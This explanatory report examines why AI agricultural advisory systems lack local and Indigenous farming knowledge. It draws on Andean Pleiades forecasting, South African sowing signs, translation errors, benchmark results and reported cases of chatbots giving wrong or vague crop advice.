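# Indigenous and Local Farming Knowledge in AI Agricultural Advisory Systems

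## What is an AI farm adviser, and what do farmers know that it does not?

An AI farm adviser is a system that uses machine learning, usually a language model, to answer farmers' questions or send them recommendations about crops, pests, soils and weather. A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to continue a piece of writing, so it can respond to a question with an answer. Farmers reach these systems by phone call, text message, app or a chat service such as WhatsApp. Many of the systems serve smallholders, who farm a small plot, often under two hectares, mainly with family labour. In *Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers*, Collis, Kinyua and colleagues (2026) put the number of farms in the world at more than 570 million, most of them this size.

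Farmers learn things about their land that research manuals seldom record, such as which weed comes up just before the soil is ready for sowing, or how many years a field needs to rest. Much of this knowledge is passed on orally, so an AI adviser that draws on manuals and general training text will lack it. Its answers are then based on what is true of a crop in a region, which may not hold for a farmer's particular slope and soil.

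### From the visiting agent to the phone

AI farm advisers grew out of extension, the public or private service that brings agricultural advice to farmers, traditionally through agents who visit them. The United States created its Cooperative Extension System under a 1914 law, and the system now links more than 100 universities to agents in most of the country's roughly 3,000 counties. Pethe (2026), in *An Agronomist in Every Pocket*, counts over 100 countries with an extension service. Extension carries knowledge mostly from research stations to farmers, though a visiting agent can at least look at the field and ask what grew there last year.

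There are far too few agents. Collis and colleagues cite ratios below one agent to 750 farmers in India and one to 1,000 in Kenya, from documents dated 2019 and 2012. Pethe puts the ratios at about one to 1,150 in India and one to 5,000 in Kenya. Government agents reach only 10% of Indian farm households, and a large-scale farmer is 22 times as likely to see one as a farmer with less than a hectare. Seed and pesticide dealers fill part of the gap, but they earn money from what they recommend.

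Broadcasting reached more farmers by replacing in-person visits with general advice. Pethe remembers *Krishi Darshan*, a weekly Indian television programme that gave the same advice to millions of farmers. A language model on a phone can reach as many people and also take questions from each of them. It also costs less than in-person advice. Rural Voice's *Digital Green's AI Farming Assistant Crosses 10 Lakh Users* puts the cost of in-person advice at as much as 3,300 rupees per farmer a year, compared with 33 rupees for FarmerChat, a chatbot from the nonprofit Digital Green.

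### One question, step by step

The five advisers that Collis and colleagues describe came out of the Agricultural Information Exchange Platform (AIEP) Initiative, which the Gates Foundation funded and the German development agency GIZ ran. Teams built them for Kenya and the Indian state of Bihar between late 2023 and early 2025. All five share a basic design, which the researchers illustrate with an imagined caller.

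The rain is late in Embu County, Kenya, and a woman who grows beans there calls an AI advisory service. After a short introduction, she asks in Swahili when she should plant. A speech recognition model transcribes her question, and a machine translation model turns it into English because the system works out its answers mostly in English. A classifier identifies the question as one about beans that needs weather data. The system gets a forecast from an outside provider and searches its stored farming documents for relevant passages, in this case planting advice and calendars for beans in Kenya. A language model receives the question and composes an answer from the forecast and these passages. The translation model turns the answer into Swahili, a speech synthesis model converts it to speech, and the farmer hears it five to eight seconds after asking.

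Real systems had trouble keeping to that time. Each spoken question uses at least four models, and one team that cut its average delay by a factor of 25 still only got it just below ten seconds. An early error can also carry through to later steps. Some Hindi speakers pronounce "mushroom" as "mushraum". The speech software wrote down a similar-sounding word, the translation model turned that word into "mosquitoes", and the farmer got an answer about the wrong thing. Paddy, which Hindi writers spell *dhaan* or *dhan*, was sometimes translated as "money".

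The stored documents make up the system's knowledge base. Most AIEP teams filled theirs with dozens to more than 100 sources, often manuals and guidelines from government agencies, the Kenyan research organisation KALRO, or CGIAR, an international network of agricultural research centres. Staff had to find the documents, negotiate access to those that somebody owned, and check the content by hand.

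In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the system first searches the knowledge base, and the language model then writes its answer from the passages found. Without RAG, a model answers from whatever its training text contained. RAG gives more control over the information behind an answer to the operator, who can correct a mistake by replacing a document. Answers can still be wrong, because the search can fetch the wrong passage or the model can add something that no passage supports.

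In fine-tuning, a developer trains an existing model further on a small, chosen set of examples, such as farmers' questions paired with good answers, until its responses become more like them. Digital Green's *Cultivating the Future* (2026) reports that the organisation fine-tunes small models such as OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini for FarmerChat so that it need not rely only on the largest ones. The choice between fine-tuning and RAG matters for anyone who wants to add local knowledge. If a village's planting rule is a document in a RAG knowledge base, somebody can later amend or remove it, whereas fine-tuning does not store the rule as a separate item in the model.

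The Embu caller's answer is based on a weather forecast and a calendar for beans in Kenya. Some AIEP teams also added soil maps and market prices. But no step collects what the caller has seen on her own plot, or the signs her neighbours use to judge that rain is near. The improvements Collis and colleagues want include a model that can generate follow-up questions for the farmer, and a vocabulary that includes the very local names people give to crops, pests and diseases.

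### Local, traditional and Indigenous knowledge

Local knowledge is what people in a place know about farming there from practice, observation and teaching. It may be centuries old or a few seasons old. Traditional knowledge is the part that one generation hands to the next, usually by word of mouth and often with stories, ceremonies and rules of conduct. It can change, but some Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people in Australia avoid the word "traditional" because to them it suggests an unchanging culture. Indigenous knowledge is local knowledge that an Indigenous people holds, often with its own rules about who may learn, use or pass it on.

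A family that moves from the highlands to a new settlement in the lowlands will know, after ten years, which corner of the plot floods and which bean the beetles leave alone. Their knowledge is local, but it is hardly traditional, since they worked it out themselves, and it is not Indigenous if they do not belong to an Indigenous people. A Quechua potato grower in Peru who farms where her grandparents farmed may hold knowledge that is local, traditional and Indigenous. Some anthropologists warn against treating the whole subject as an Indigenous one, because that leaves out the *campesinos*, the peasant farmers of Latin America, who know a great deal about their land even though many of them do not count as Indigenous in official or academic usage.

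### Signs and rotations, with the reasons behind them

Farmers have reasons for local knowledge that can otherwise look like a collection of sayings. For *Acknowledging a Global South phenological science* (Magaya and Fitchett, 2026), Magaya interviewed 30 farmers about these reasons in two Indigenous communities in South Africa, Umzimkulu and Lusikisiki. All were over 30 years old and had done subsistence farming there for at least 15 years.

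Spring opens the sowing season in both places, and farmers recognise it by what grows, flowers and flies. In Umzimkulu, two wild greens, *udwabaza* and *ucadolo*, come up in the gardens shortly before sowing time. "They show that now we can sow," one farmer said. A wild plant emerges in response to the conditions in that ground that year, which a printed calendar cannot reflect.

Farmers can tell the season from the greens, but not the exact day to sow. They wait until the spring rains have begun to sow maize, their staple. They often plant potatoes earlier in the same garden, while the soil is still dry, because they consider potatoes hardy enough to wait for water. If a flock of pied crows turns up within seven days of sowing, farmers take it as a sign that the maize has begun to sprout, since the crows eat it at that stage.

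In the high Andes of Peru and Bolivia, potato growers use a field for only a year or two and then rest it for several. Resting the field restores the soil's fertility and reduces the number of nematodes, tiny worms that attack potatoes and multiply when the crop stays in the same ground (Orlove, Chiang and Cane, 2004, *Etnoclimatología de los Andes*). Whole villages keep to a common rotation, sometimes across thousands of fields, because their sheep, cattle and llamas graze the resting land and have to leave before anyone plants it again. The right planting date for one family therefore depends on what the neighbours are doing, and advice that considers only the potatoes and not the grazing animals could be bad.

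### The Pleiades and the potato harvest

The same potato growers forecast the rainy season by looking at the stars. On the night of San Juan, 24 June, close to the longest night of the southern year, Aymara- and Quechua-speaking villagers climb the mountains and wait for the hours before dawn. NASA's *Stars, Clouds, Crops* describes how they look north-east for the Pleiades, a star cluster low over the horizon at that season, and judge how bright and large it appears. If it looks big and bright, they expect good rains from October and plant at the usual time. If it looks small and dim, they expect late, sparse rains and delay planting by several weeks. A text from about 1600 records the belief.

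Orlove, Chiang and Cane (2000), in *Forecasting Andean rainfall and crop yield from the influence of El Nino*, offered a physical explanation based on El Niño, the warming of the eastern tropical Pacific that recurs every few years. In an El Niño year, more high cirrus cloud than usual spreads over the region in June, above ten kilometres and too thin to see. Because the Pleiades are so low in the sky, their light crosses a long stretch of air, and even this thin cloud dims it. The researchers estimated that the cluster's brightness changes by a factor of 1.1 to 2.5. On a clear night an observer can make out eleven stars, compared with six on a hazier night, and the cluster looks about a quarter wider, which explains why farmers speak of its size.

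Months later, the same El Niño reduces the rain. High-altitude winds over the Andes blow more often from the west, which stops moist air in the Amazon basin from rising onto the plateau. Potatoes planted in dry ground send up weak shoots, so it makes sense to plant later when the rains will be late.

The researchers drew their list of twelve villages from ethnographies, folklore collections and unpublished theses. In ten of the twelve, the records showed that farmers moved the planting date according to what they saw. Data from four weather stations for 1962 to 1988 confirmed that El Niño years are drier, and harvest figures from the Puno region of Peru showed smaller potato crops in those years. The researchers needed two satellite records of cloud, because one had good coverage but lumped thin cirrus together with other high cloud, and the other could detect very thin cirrus but had poor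 coverage. They also considered other possible causes of the dimming of the stars. Saharan dust left little trace over the Andes, while water vapour and turbulence increase with El Niño but dim the stars much less than cloud does.

The evidence on how often the farmers are right is thinner. Orlove and colleagues give an accuracy of about 65%, against 55 to 60% for the scientific forecasts of the time made about as far ahead. But they based that figure on a modest correlation (−0.3) between high cloud in late June and rainfall in the following season, both measured from satellites, rather than on the farmers' own forecasts. For those, they found only five cases in which a researcher had noted the prediction in June and then learned how the harvest turned out. All five were correct, which would happen by luck about 3% of the time. Five is a very small number, though, and correct forecasts may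 have been more likely to be published.

### What a sentence can hold

The rule "dim Pleiades, plant late" is easy to write down, translate and put in a knowledge base, but the way farmers on the mountain read the stars is harder to store. Sternlof (2000) reported in *Science And Folklore Converge In Andean Weather Forecasts Based On The Stars* that villages combine four or five visual features in different ways, and that some watch for about ten days while others rely on a single night. Observers also have to compare this year's stars with their memory of earlier years. Some villagers consider where the brightest star sits relative to the others, a feature the researchers could not explain.

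Philosophers call this sort of ability tacit knowledge, which people show in what they do but cannot fully put into words. Farmers differ in how much of it they have. Agro-Insight describes a study of Andean farmers by a researcher named Claverías, in which each farmer read several signs, including stars, birds and cactus, and some were better observers than others. Their forecasts also differed, with 59% of the sample expecting a normal or dry year and 16% still undecided.

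The South African signs raise the same difficulty. In Lusikisiki, the croak of the frog *uvethe* means drizzle and that of *iselesele* means heavy rain. This rule is easy to write down, but it is useless to somebody who cannot tell the two frogs apart. Farmers in both communities also count the smell of mud as a sign of coming rain, and it is hard to see how a written description could teach someone to recognise it. An adviser built on RAG works with passages of text, so it could tell a young farmer in Peru what dim stars mean but leave her unable to judge whether tonight's stars are dim.

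Written rules can also go out of date. Farmers in both South African communities told Magaya and Fitchett that the signs had become less reliable. In Lusikisiki, two plants that once marked the time to sow on the river flats have disappeared. People who look for the plants each spring notice that they are gone, but a rule in the knowledge base stays the same until somebody edits it.

### How many farmers use these systems

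Use of AI farm advisers grew quickly in 2026, above all in India. Digital Green's *Local Knowledge for Farmers at Scale* reports that by June 2026 FarmerChat had reached more than 1.6 million farmers and given more than 8 million answers, in 16 languages across India, Kenya, Ethiopia, Nigeria, Brazil and Zimbabwe. The Indian state of Maharashtra has its own chatbot, MahaVISTAAR, which had more than 3 million downloads in its first few months, according to the World Bank's *Small AI Transforms Farming in India* (2026). Much like the Embu system, it translates where necessary, searches sources such as research institutes and India's Department of Agriculture, and shows the farmer where the answer came from.

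India also has a national service, Bharat-VISTAAR, which the Press Information Bureau, the government's press office, describes as a multilingual AI tool that combines the government's AgriStack data portals with material from the Indian Council of Agricultural Research. Its first phase opened in February 2026 in Hindi and English. The title of NITI Aayog's *How Bharat-VISTAAR Is Connecting 140M+ Farmers to Smarter Agriculture* gives the number of farmers the service is meant to reach, not the number who use it. In November 2026 the state of Telangana announced that its farmers would get AI advice in Telugu, according to the Telugu-language news outlet Andhrajyothy (2026).

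Download and registration totals are a poor measure of how often people ask questions. Kisan Sarathi, an older Indian platform that connects farmers with human experts, had 29.5 million registered farmers in June 2026. Prokerala's *Kisan Sarathi connects nearly 3 crore farmers with digital advisory services* (2026) reports 1.92 million queries since the platform's launch in 2021, roughly one for every 15 registered farmers. Almost all of these farmers had signed up in person at a local farm science centre, and only 21,517 through the mobile app.

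## Why is local knowledge missing from the models and their sources?

When an AI adviser answers a farmer's question, it can draw only on what someone has recorded in a form that developers could find and use. Local knowledge is lost at several earlier stages, starting in the field.

### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

To judge whether a field is ready for planting, a farmer may squeeze a handful of soil to see whether it crumbles. An older farmer teaching this to a nephew has no reason to write it down, because they are in the field together.

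Knowledge that served many farms at once could go unwritten too. In the Aeon essay *Holes in the web*, Cornell University researcher Deepak Varuvel Dennison describes how the Neeruganti community managed the linked lakes of Bengaluru, in southern India, for centuries. The Neerugantis told farmers which crops to grow based on the rains, and often suggested varieties that needed less water. They also dug silt out of the lakes and planted the banks to limit erosion. Then the city turned to borewells and distant dams, and from the late 1960s the Green Revolution brought in crops that needed more water and fertiliser. Many Neerugantis left for other work. People now restoring the lakes ask the community's elders for advice, because the knowledge exists only in the elders' memory and their own language.

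*Rethinking Indic AI from a Lens of Cultural Heritage Preservation* (2026) notes that Indigenous communities' knowledge may be available mostly as speech. A model trained on text can't learn this knowledge unless someone records and transcribes it, and the people who could be recorded are often old.

### What visitors wrote down

Much of the local knowledge that was written down was recorded by visitors in notebooks or on forms. The blogger Ram parodies the process in a mock interview between a surveyor and a farmer. The farmer has worked the land for 25 years, but the data sheet shows five years of experience. The farmer lists paddy, groundnut, legumes, vegetables and a few fruit trees, and the entry for crop knowledge is 3. Because the surveyor asks where the farmer gets weather information, the sheet lists a radio and a phone but nothing about how the farmer judges the weather.

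A visitor can also record a practice correctly but leave out the conditions under which it works. In Umzimkulu, farmers plant potatoes in dry soil but wait for rain before planting maize. A report that "farmers here plant before the rains" would accurately describe how they grow potatoes, but following it would be a mistake with maize.

Language also contributes to the gap. Khanna and Li (2025), in *Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe*, point out that commercial language software still relies heavily on translations and grammars that missionaries wrote in colonial times. McKenna and Tshuma (2026), in *Insidious by Design*, argue that African names and experiences enter the training data, but the concepts used to interpret them come from Europe and North America. Their evidence is a small set of answers from four chatbots, and none of the prompts was about farming. A farming equivalent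 might be an outsider's land survey that lists a resting field in the Andes as unused, although the whole village grazes its animals there.

### Why models favour what is well documented

More local knowledge is lost in training. Common Crawl, a public archive of more than 300 billion web pages, is one of the largest sources of training text. According to the Aeon essay, 44% of it is in English, which about 20% of people speak. Hindi speakers make up about 7.5% of the world's population, but only 0.2% of the archive is in Hindi, so English has about 80 times as much text as Hindi relative to its number of speakers. Tamil, with more than 86 million speakers, accounts for 0.04% of the archive.

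Khanna and Li gave each of the world's 7,613 living languages one score for its strength in daily life, based on its number of first-language speakers and how well it passes between generations, and another for its presence online, based on sources such as web pages and Wikipedia. About 27% of languages were above the median for strength in daily life but below it for online presence. The researchers call these "Invisible Giants" and find most of them in Africa, South and Southeast Asia and the Indigenous regions of the Americas. They also write that these roughly 2,000 languages have millions of speakers, but that cannot be true of most of them, because only a few hundred languages in the world have even one million. Javanese fits the name better, with more than 69 million speakers and very little text on the platforms that supply training data.

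A model also tends to exaggerate whatever is most common in its training text. In Dennison's example, the training text names pizza as a favourite food 60% of the time, pasta 30% and biriyani 10%. Over 100 tries, the model may answer "pizza" well over 60 times and hardly ever mention biriyani. Developers can adjust how varied the answers are, but a farm adviser should not give two neighbours different advice at random, which is a good reason to keep the model close to its most likely answer. That answer is good for most questions, but it can be wrong for a farmer whose valley is an exception to what most of the text describes.

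Researchers have measured similar gaps in other subjects. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of work on rare facts, reports that models rank American holidays accurately but do much worse on cultural events in sub-Saharan Africa and Southeast Asia, where they omit or invent information. *Understanding the Geospatial Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs* (2025) tested how well models could reconstruct routes people had travelled and found performance gaps of up to 50% between Africa and North America. One model, GPT-4.1, did surprisingly well in South Asia, mostly on hiking trails in Bhutan. This may be because trekkers post those routes online, while people rarely post the paths between farmers' terraces.

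### What developers put in the knowledge base

RAG could make up for some of this, because developers choose the documents. The AIEP teams in Kenya and Bihar chose mostly manuals and guidelines from research institutes and government agencies. Collis and colleagues explain that even this was hard, because most good, current farming information existed only in English. Translating it did not help when the content left out important crops or had no practical advice for the region. Nobody kept a central list of existing material, so the teams duplicated much of one another's work in finding and checking it.

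Manuals are by far the easiest source to add to an advisory system. One agreement with an institute can bring in hundreds of pages that its scientists have already checked. To add one village's planting rule, developers would have to visit the village, record and translate the rule, and find someone who can judge whether it is sound.

Other developers have made the same choice. *KrishokBondhu* (2025) describes a telephone adviser for Bengali-speaking farmers. Its developers built the knowledge base from PDFs and scanned documents they considered authoritative, and they observe that much farming knowledge is in English or in technical Bengali that farmers may find hard to follow. In *AgriRegion*, Fanuel, Mahmoud and colleagues (2025) set out to fix advice that is right for one region but wrong for another. Their system filters passages by location, but it searches only documents from local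 extension services. This makes the advice more local, but practices that the extension services never wrote up are still missing.

Developers also have a legal reason to rely on official sources. Dennison spoke to a senior leader behind a chatbot that serves more than 8 million farmers in four countries. The leader acknowledged that its answers leave out many local practices that might work, because the research literature does not document them. According to Dennison, an organisation that relied on recognised sources has a defence if the advice goes wrong. He names neither the leader nor the chatbot, so this is one person's account, but it fits what the AIEP teams put in their knowledge bases.

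Even documented practices can be left out if they haven't been scientifically tested. Perumal Vivekanandan, the founder of the Indian nonprofit SEVA, has gone from village to village and documented more than 8,600 local practices and adaptations. Funders question whether the practices are scientifically sound. Universities could test them but see little to gain, and some have suggested that SEVA pay for the studies itself. SEVA cannot afford to, so the practices stay out of the literature that chatbot developers rely on.

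*Grounding AI in practice*, from the International Food Policy Research Institute (IFPRI), says that decades of research have shown the value of lead farmers, farmer groups and field schools, through which advice becomes part of local knowledge. Unlike extension at its best, many of the new AI services seem to have no connection to these networks.

### Words that get lost on the way

Even if a local practice is in the knowledge base, the system has to interpret the farmer's question correctly to retrieve it. AIEP callers were speaking Hindi, a language that speech and translation tools generally handle well, when "mushrooms" was turned into "mosquitoes" and "paddy" into "money". The paddy mistake came from the translation systems of Google and Bhashini, the Indian government's language platform, which Collis and colleagues count among the best available. Both words are common on farms but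 much rarer in general conversation, so a tool that handles everyday Hindi well can still misinterpret a farmer's question.

Speech recognition and translation are harder for smaller languages. For Gikuyu, which is spoken in central Kenya, Digital Green and two partners collected 275 hours of speech from more than 500 farmers and validated 76 hours of it. The speech recogniser they trained on these recordings was the best for Gikuyu at the time, but the results were much poorer when they connected it to a translation model. One likely cause is the small mark written over some Gikuyu vowels. Gikuyu has no standard spelling, different models write the mark differently, and the translation can change a great deal depending on which version the translation model receives.

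Plant names are especially easy to lose. Dennison cites a study of medicinal plants in North America, the north-west Amazon and New Guinea, which found that more than 75% of 12,495 uses were known in only one local language. If a farmer in Umzimkulu asks about *udwabaza*, one of the greens that mark sowing time there, a translation model that does not know the word may replace it with "weed". The system would then search its documents for weed control. More training text does not always prevent such mistakes. *Toward human-centered AI-assisted terminology work* (San Martín, 2025) cites a test in German, which has plenty of text, where several models mixed up regional words and invented others.

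This loss may shrink the fastest. The best models can already translate and answer in one step for Swahili and Hindi, which removes one source of error. Collis and colleagues also report that OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 were substantially better than earlier models at some tasks in some smaller languages, though not in all of them.

### How much is really absent?

Models do contain some local knowledge. The Andean rule about the Pleiades is in a scientific paper and on a NASA website, so it is very likely in the training text of every large model. Ethnobotanists have published lists of plants and their uses for decades. Enough of this material exists that *IKTRACE* (2026) presents software for finding Indigenous knowledge in academic papers, partly because AI developers already harvest web content for training.

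Farmers also appear in recordings. Pethe credits Digital Green with a method of farmer-to-farmer video extension that cut the cost of getting one farmer to change one practice from about $35 to about $3.50. The videos were meant to spread advice, though, so a farmer on screen may be demonstrating a technique that came from a research station. Digital Green also holds more than 100,000 voice notes and has used over 2.2 million farmers' questions to build a set of model answers, which reviewers vet.

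A model may not mention local knowledge even when its training text includes it. A model that can explain the Pleiades rule to a student who asks about it may never mention it to a Bolivian farmer who asks when to plant potatoes, because most text about planting potatoes doesn't mention stars. Letting the model search the web might not solve this. *Web search in Latin America* (2026) found that language models with web search used less local and less diverse news than ordinary search engines did. That finding is about news, but models could also underuse local farming groups' pages when they search for farming advice.

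### What tests of the models show

Direct tests of what models know about minor crops or traditional farming practices are hard to find. The closest substitute is *BhashaBench V1* (Devane, Nauman and colleagues, 2025), a set of 74,166 questions in English and Hindi from more than 40 kinds of Indian government and professional exams. The questions cover agriculture, law, finance and Ayurveda, a traditional Indian system of medicine. Most are multiple choice with up to four options, so guessing would score around 25%.

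| Model | Agriculture, English | Agriculture, Hindi | Ayurveda, both languages | Finance, both languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 75% | 65% | 60% | 55% |
| Qwen3-235B | 75% | 64% | 58% | 61% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 71% | 60% | 53% | 71% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 63% | 45% | 46% | 61% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 47% | 35% | 35% | 34% |

Every model in the table did worse on agriculture in Hindi than in English, by 10 to 18 points. The Hindi set had far fewer questions and was not matched to the English one, so some of the gap may come from the questions themselves. Devane and colleagues take the low Ayurveda scores as a sign that models struggle with traditional knowledge. That is plausible, but GPT-4o did even worse on finance, which is well documented. Ayurveda also has textbooks and exams, unlike a village's sowing signs. Some of the state exams include local farming topics, but the researchers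 give no separate score for them.

Larger models contain more agricultural knowledge, but no increase in size can add a practice that nobody recorded. On the agriculture questions, the smaller version of OpenAI's gpt-oss model scored 45% and the larger one 69%. *AgriEval* (2025), a Chinese test covering 29 areas of agriculture, found that models with fewer than 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers set in training) averaged 34%, and that larger models generally did better. Farm advisory systems often use small models to save money. KrishokBondhu, for example, uses one with 4 billion parameters. The models in the table are also between one and three years old, and current ones would probably score higher.

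A test for Tibetan medicine comes closer to what farming would need. *TreeProbe* (2026) observes that models without a good grasp of Tibetan medicine tend to fall back on Western or Chinese medicine. To catch this, physicians wrote wrong answers that would be right in another medical system. A farming version might offer the standard research-station planting date as a wrong answer to a question about a village that plants by other signs.

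For the AIEP Initiative's own test, agronomists in Kenya and India put together 114 questions, some their own and some that farmers commonly ask, and wrote a reference answer to each. They rated the answers of several models very highly and found no statistically significant difference between the models. Since the agronomists wrote the reference answers and did the marking, the test shows that the models can reproduce what agronomists know. Collis and colleagues also had trouble finding questions with a single right answer, because the best advice often depended on what had grown on the plot before, how much fertiliser the farmer had already used, and what she could afford to buy.

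## What goes wrong when the advice is generic?

Suppose a maize farmer asks an AI adviser how much fertiliser to use. The answer may be wrong, such as a dose three times higher than any agronomist would recommend. It may be true but too vague to act on, such as "apply the recommended dose for your area". The recommended dose may be profitable on most farms in the county but lose money on her hillside, where the soil is worn out. Or it may be right for her field but cost more than she can afford.

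Better models and better documents can prevent much of the false advice. The other failures are harder to fix this way because the missing information is specific to one farm, such as its soil, its distance from a market, and how much money the household has. An adviser has to get that information from the farmer or from someone else who knows the place.

### False advice

In August 2026 a 67-year-old farmer in Chuzhou, in eastern China, lost the sesame seedlings on about 25 acres after following a chatbot's advice on weeds and pests, according to TechRadar's *Farmer ends up killing 25 acres of his crops after trusting AI*. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese farmer trusted AI advice successfuly for a year* (2026) adds that the farmer, Wu, doubted the app at first, but after about a year of useful answers he trusted it enough to spray without asking an expert. The English reports garble the chemical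 names, but one of the weedkillers appears to be fomesafen, which soybean growers use against broad-leaved weeds, and sesame is also a broad-leaved plant.

Researchers had warned of this kind of mistake soon after ChatGPT came out. For *Large language models and agricultural extension services* (2023), Tzachor, Devare and colleagues asked it for technical advice for Nigerian farmers who grow cassava, a starchy root that is a staple across much of Africa. They used versions 3.5 and 4, both long out of date. Accounts of what they found differ. According to *GPT's inaccuracies in agriculture could lead to crop losses and food crises* (2024), a press release from Tzachor's university, the chatbot recommended applying herbicides at the wrong time, which would have damaged the crop. Three of Tzachor's co-authors wrote on IFPRI's website that the answers on weeds were "not technically inaccurate",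 but were too generic, because they left out what to do at each stage of the crop's growth, or too expensive for smallholders to follow.

Both accounts could describe the same chatbot answer, though neither quotes it. A herbicide may be safe before cassava sprouts and harmful afterwards. If the chatbot recommends it without mentioning the stage, a farmer could spray too late and ruin the crop, so a vague answer can do as much damage as a false one.

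### ChatGPT against six extension agents

A fairer test compares a chatbot with the people farmers would otherwise ask. Ibrahim, Senthilkumar and Saito (2024) did this for the Africa Rice Center (AfricaRice) in *Evaluating responses by ChatGPT to farmers’ questions on irrigated lowland rice cultivation*. In June 2023 they asked 107 rice farmers in Kano State, northern Nigeria, what they wanted to know from an extension agent, and merged the replies into 32 questions. ChatGPT and six extension agents, three of whom could consult extension materials, answered all of them. Four local rice experts then scored every answer for quality and local relevance, from 1 (very poor) to 5 (very good), without knowing who had written it.

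ChatGPT's average score was 3.8, compared with 3.2 for the agents without materials and 3.3 for those with them. It got the top mark 40% of the time, compared with 6% and 8% for the two groups of agents. When the agents saw its answers afterwards, all six rated them better than their own.

The set-up probably helped the chatbot. The agents were writing by hand in an office, and their answers averaged about 10 words, compared with the chatbot's 335. An agent who writes "35–40 kg/ha" on a form might explain much more in a field. The researchers also made sure each question mentioned Kano State and how the rice was grown, details a farmer on the phone may leave out.

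ChatGPT's average also hides some bad answers. These are four of the questions on which it did poorly:

| Question | An agent's answer | ChatGPT's answer | Agents' scores (without / with materials) | ChatGPT's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How much seed per hectare for transplanted rice? | 35–40 kg | 80–120 kg | 3.5 / 3.5 | 2.5 |
| When to sow directly in the dry season? | Mid-January to mid-February | November to December | 3.8 / 4.0 | 2.5 |
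| Is there financial help to buy chemical inputs? | No | Various government programmes | 2.8 / 3.0 | 2.8 |
| How to apply fertiliser? | Four bags of compound fertiliser, then two of urea, per hectare | Test the soil, follow the results and split the dose | 3.0 / 2.8 | 2.3 |

A farmer who followed ChatGPT's seed rate would buy at least twice as much seed as she needed. ChatGPT's best scores, 4.8 out of 5, included its answers on controlling stem borers, managing weeds and dealing with salty soil. Good advice on those subjects is similar across many rice-growing countries, whereas sowing dates and seed rates depend on the place. The extension agents' scores did not predict which questions ChatGPT would get wrong, so its errors were not simply due to some questions being hard for everyone. Ibrahim and colleagues advised against letting farmers use the chatbot directly and suggested that it draft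 answers for agents to correct.

### What later models do

Later models still make mistakes about chemicals, even when given the right document. In *KrishokChat*, Reza, Nimi and Shahid (2026) built a large set of Bengali questions from 284 official farming publications in Bangladesh and tested six models on it. For questions about treatments, they counted an answer as correct only if the chemical, dose and unit all matched the source.

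Without the source passage, the best model, a version of Google's Gemini 2.5, was right 44% of the time. When the researchers gave it the exact passage that held the answer, it reached 52%, and the highest score by any model was 54%. Between 4% and 7% of the answers still contained chemical details that the passage did not support. A real advisory system built on RAG has to find the passage first, so it could do worse.

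The results also show that a model can avoid false statements by saying little. Without the passage, the small Llama 3.1 8B gave unsupported chemical advice in only 2% of its answers, but just 12% of its answers were correct. With the passage, it gave definite answers more often. Correct answers rose to 31%, and answers with unsupported chemical advice rose to 5%.

All six models are small or old by late-2026 standards, and the strongest current ones would probably do better. The marking was also strict enough to fail some answers that were only incomplete. But like the agronomists' test that Collis and colleagues describe, this test does not measure how well an answer fits a particular farm. Reza and colleagues deliberately left out knowledge that farmers pass to one another, so a model could get full marks without having any of it.

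### Pest control without pesticides

*General-purpose AI models can generate actionable knowledge on agroecological crop protection* (Wyckhuys, 2025) is more favorable to general-purpose models. Agroecological crop protection means controlling pests, weeds and diseases with natural enemies, plant extracts and changes in how the crop is grown. Farmers often know little about these methods because the evidence is behind paywalls or in technical papers, or because pesticide sellers distort it.

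In mid-2025 Wyckhuys asked the free version of ChatGPT-4o and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which could search the web, to review the research on nine problems: three insects (silverleaf whitefly, cotton bollworm and diamondback moth), three plant diseases (potato late blight, wheat rust and Fusarium head blight) and three weeds (barnyard grass, horseweed and amaranth). For each natural enemy or method, the models had to report how well it worked in the laboratory and in the field.

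ChatGPT and DeepSeek both fabricated information. DeepSeek described a virus that attacks the whitefly, with references, although no such virus is known. Both listed the microbe *Nosema bombycis* as killing most whiteflies, although nobody has recorded it affecting them. ChatGPT gave laboratory results for reduced tillage, and DeepSeek gave them for planting hedgerows, although neither practice can be carried out in a laboratory. DeepSeek counted one fungus twice, under its old and new names. ChatGPT's review of field results from around the world left out the predators of the diamondback moth.

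DeepSeek and ChatGPT did better on the broad picture. They estimated that the best field results of predatory insects averaged 73% to 85%, depending on the pest, close to a published average of 73% across many crops. Wyckhuys concludes that both models got the general trends right and could support farm decisions if an expert checks their output. Rough information may be enough to show a farmer that alternatives to spraying exist.

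That conclusion about trends is fair, but it is less helpful to a farmer deciding what to buy. The farmer has to choose a particular fungus or wasp, and the two models' field figures for the same agent were almost unrelated. DeepSeek's stated count of papers read was also far higher than ChatGPT's, reaching 4,691 for a single question. The model generated these counts itself, so they are weak evidence that it read close to that many, and Wyckhuys acknowledges that fabrication could explain part of its lead.

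### True but too vague

In the Kano test, ChatGPT advised farmers to test their soil and follow the results when applying fertiliser. This is sound textbook advice, but it doesn't tell a farmer with no laboratory nearby how many bags to buy. The evaluators gave the answer 2.3 out of 5.

Heeg and Kadir (2026), in *What AI Cannot Know*, found the same problem with a newer model, ChatGPT-5.4. They each asked it, "Why are my tomatoes so small?", one from Ontario and the other from Turkey, and both received a list of common causes, such as uneven watering, too much nitrogen and too little sun. Neither answer began with a question about where the tomatoes were growing, though a field, a greenhouse and a back garden call for different care. One answer included advice to water "deeply" two or three times a week, and Heeg and Kadir point out that a beginner can't tell what deep watering is without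 seeing what it does to the soil. They also object that the recommended minimum of six to eight hours of direct sun is too low. That complaint is weaker, because the figure is only a minimum and American extension services commonly give it too.

Their wider argument is about "relational knowledge", their term for what people learn by working with a piece of land, its animals and one another over many years. Heeg's father learned some of it as a teenager in Ontario, when his uncle handed him soil from a field that looked dry enough to plant and told him to feel how wet it still was.

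Kadir's example is the *mazar*, a shrine where Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people of north-western China, gather on pilgrimage. When asked how to learn about these shrines, ChatGPT recommended books and scholars but did not suggest joining a pilgrimage. It also left out the customs that govern visits. Some shrines hold festivals only at certain times of year, and only women attend some of them. One piece of music belongs at the tomb of the musician it is named after. Heeg and Kadir conclude that the problem goes beyond missing data, because a written description cannot replace taking part.

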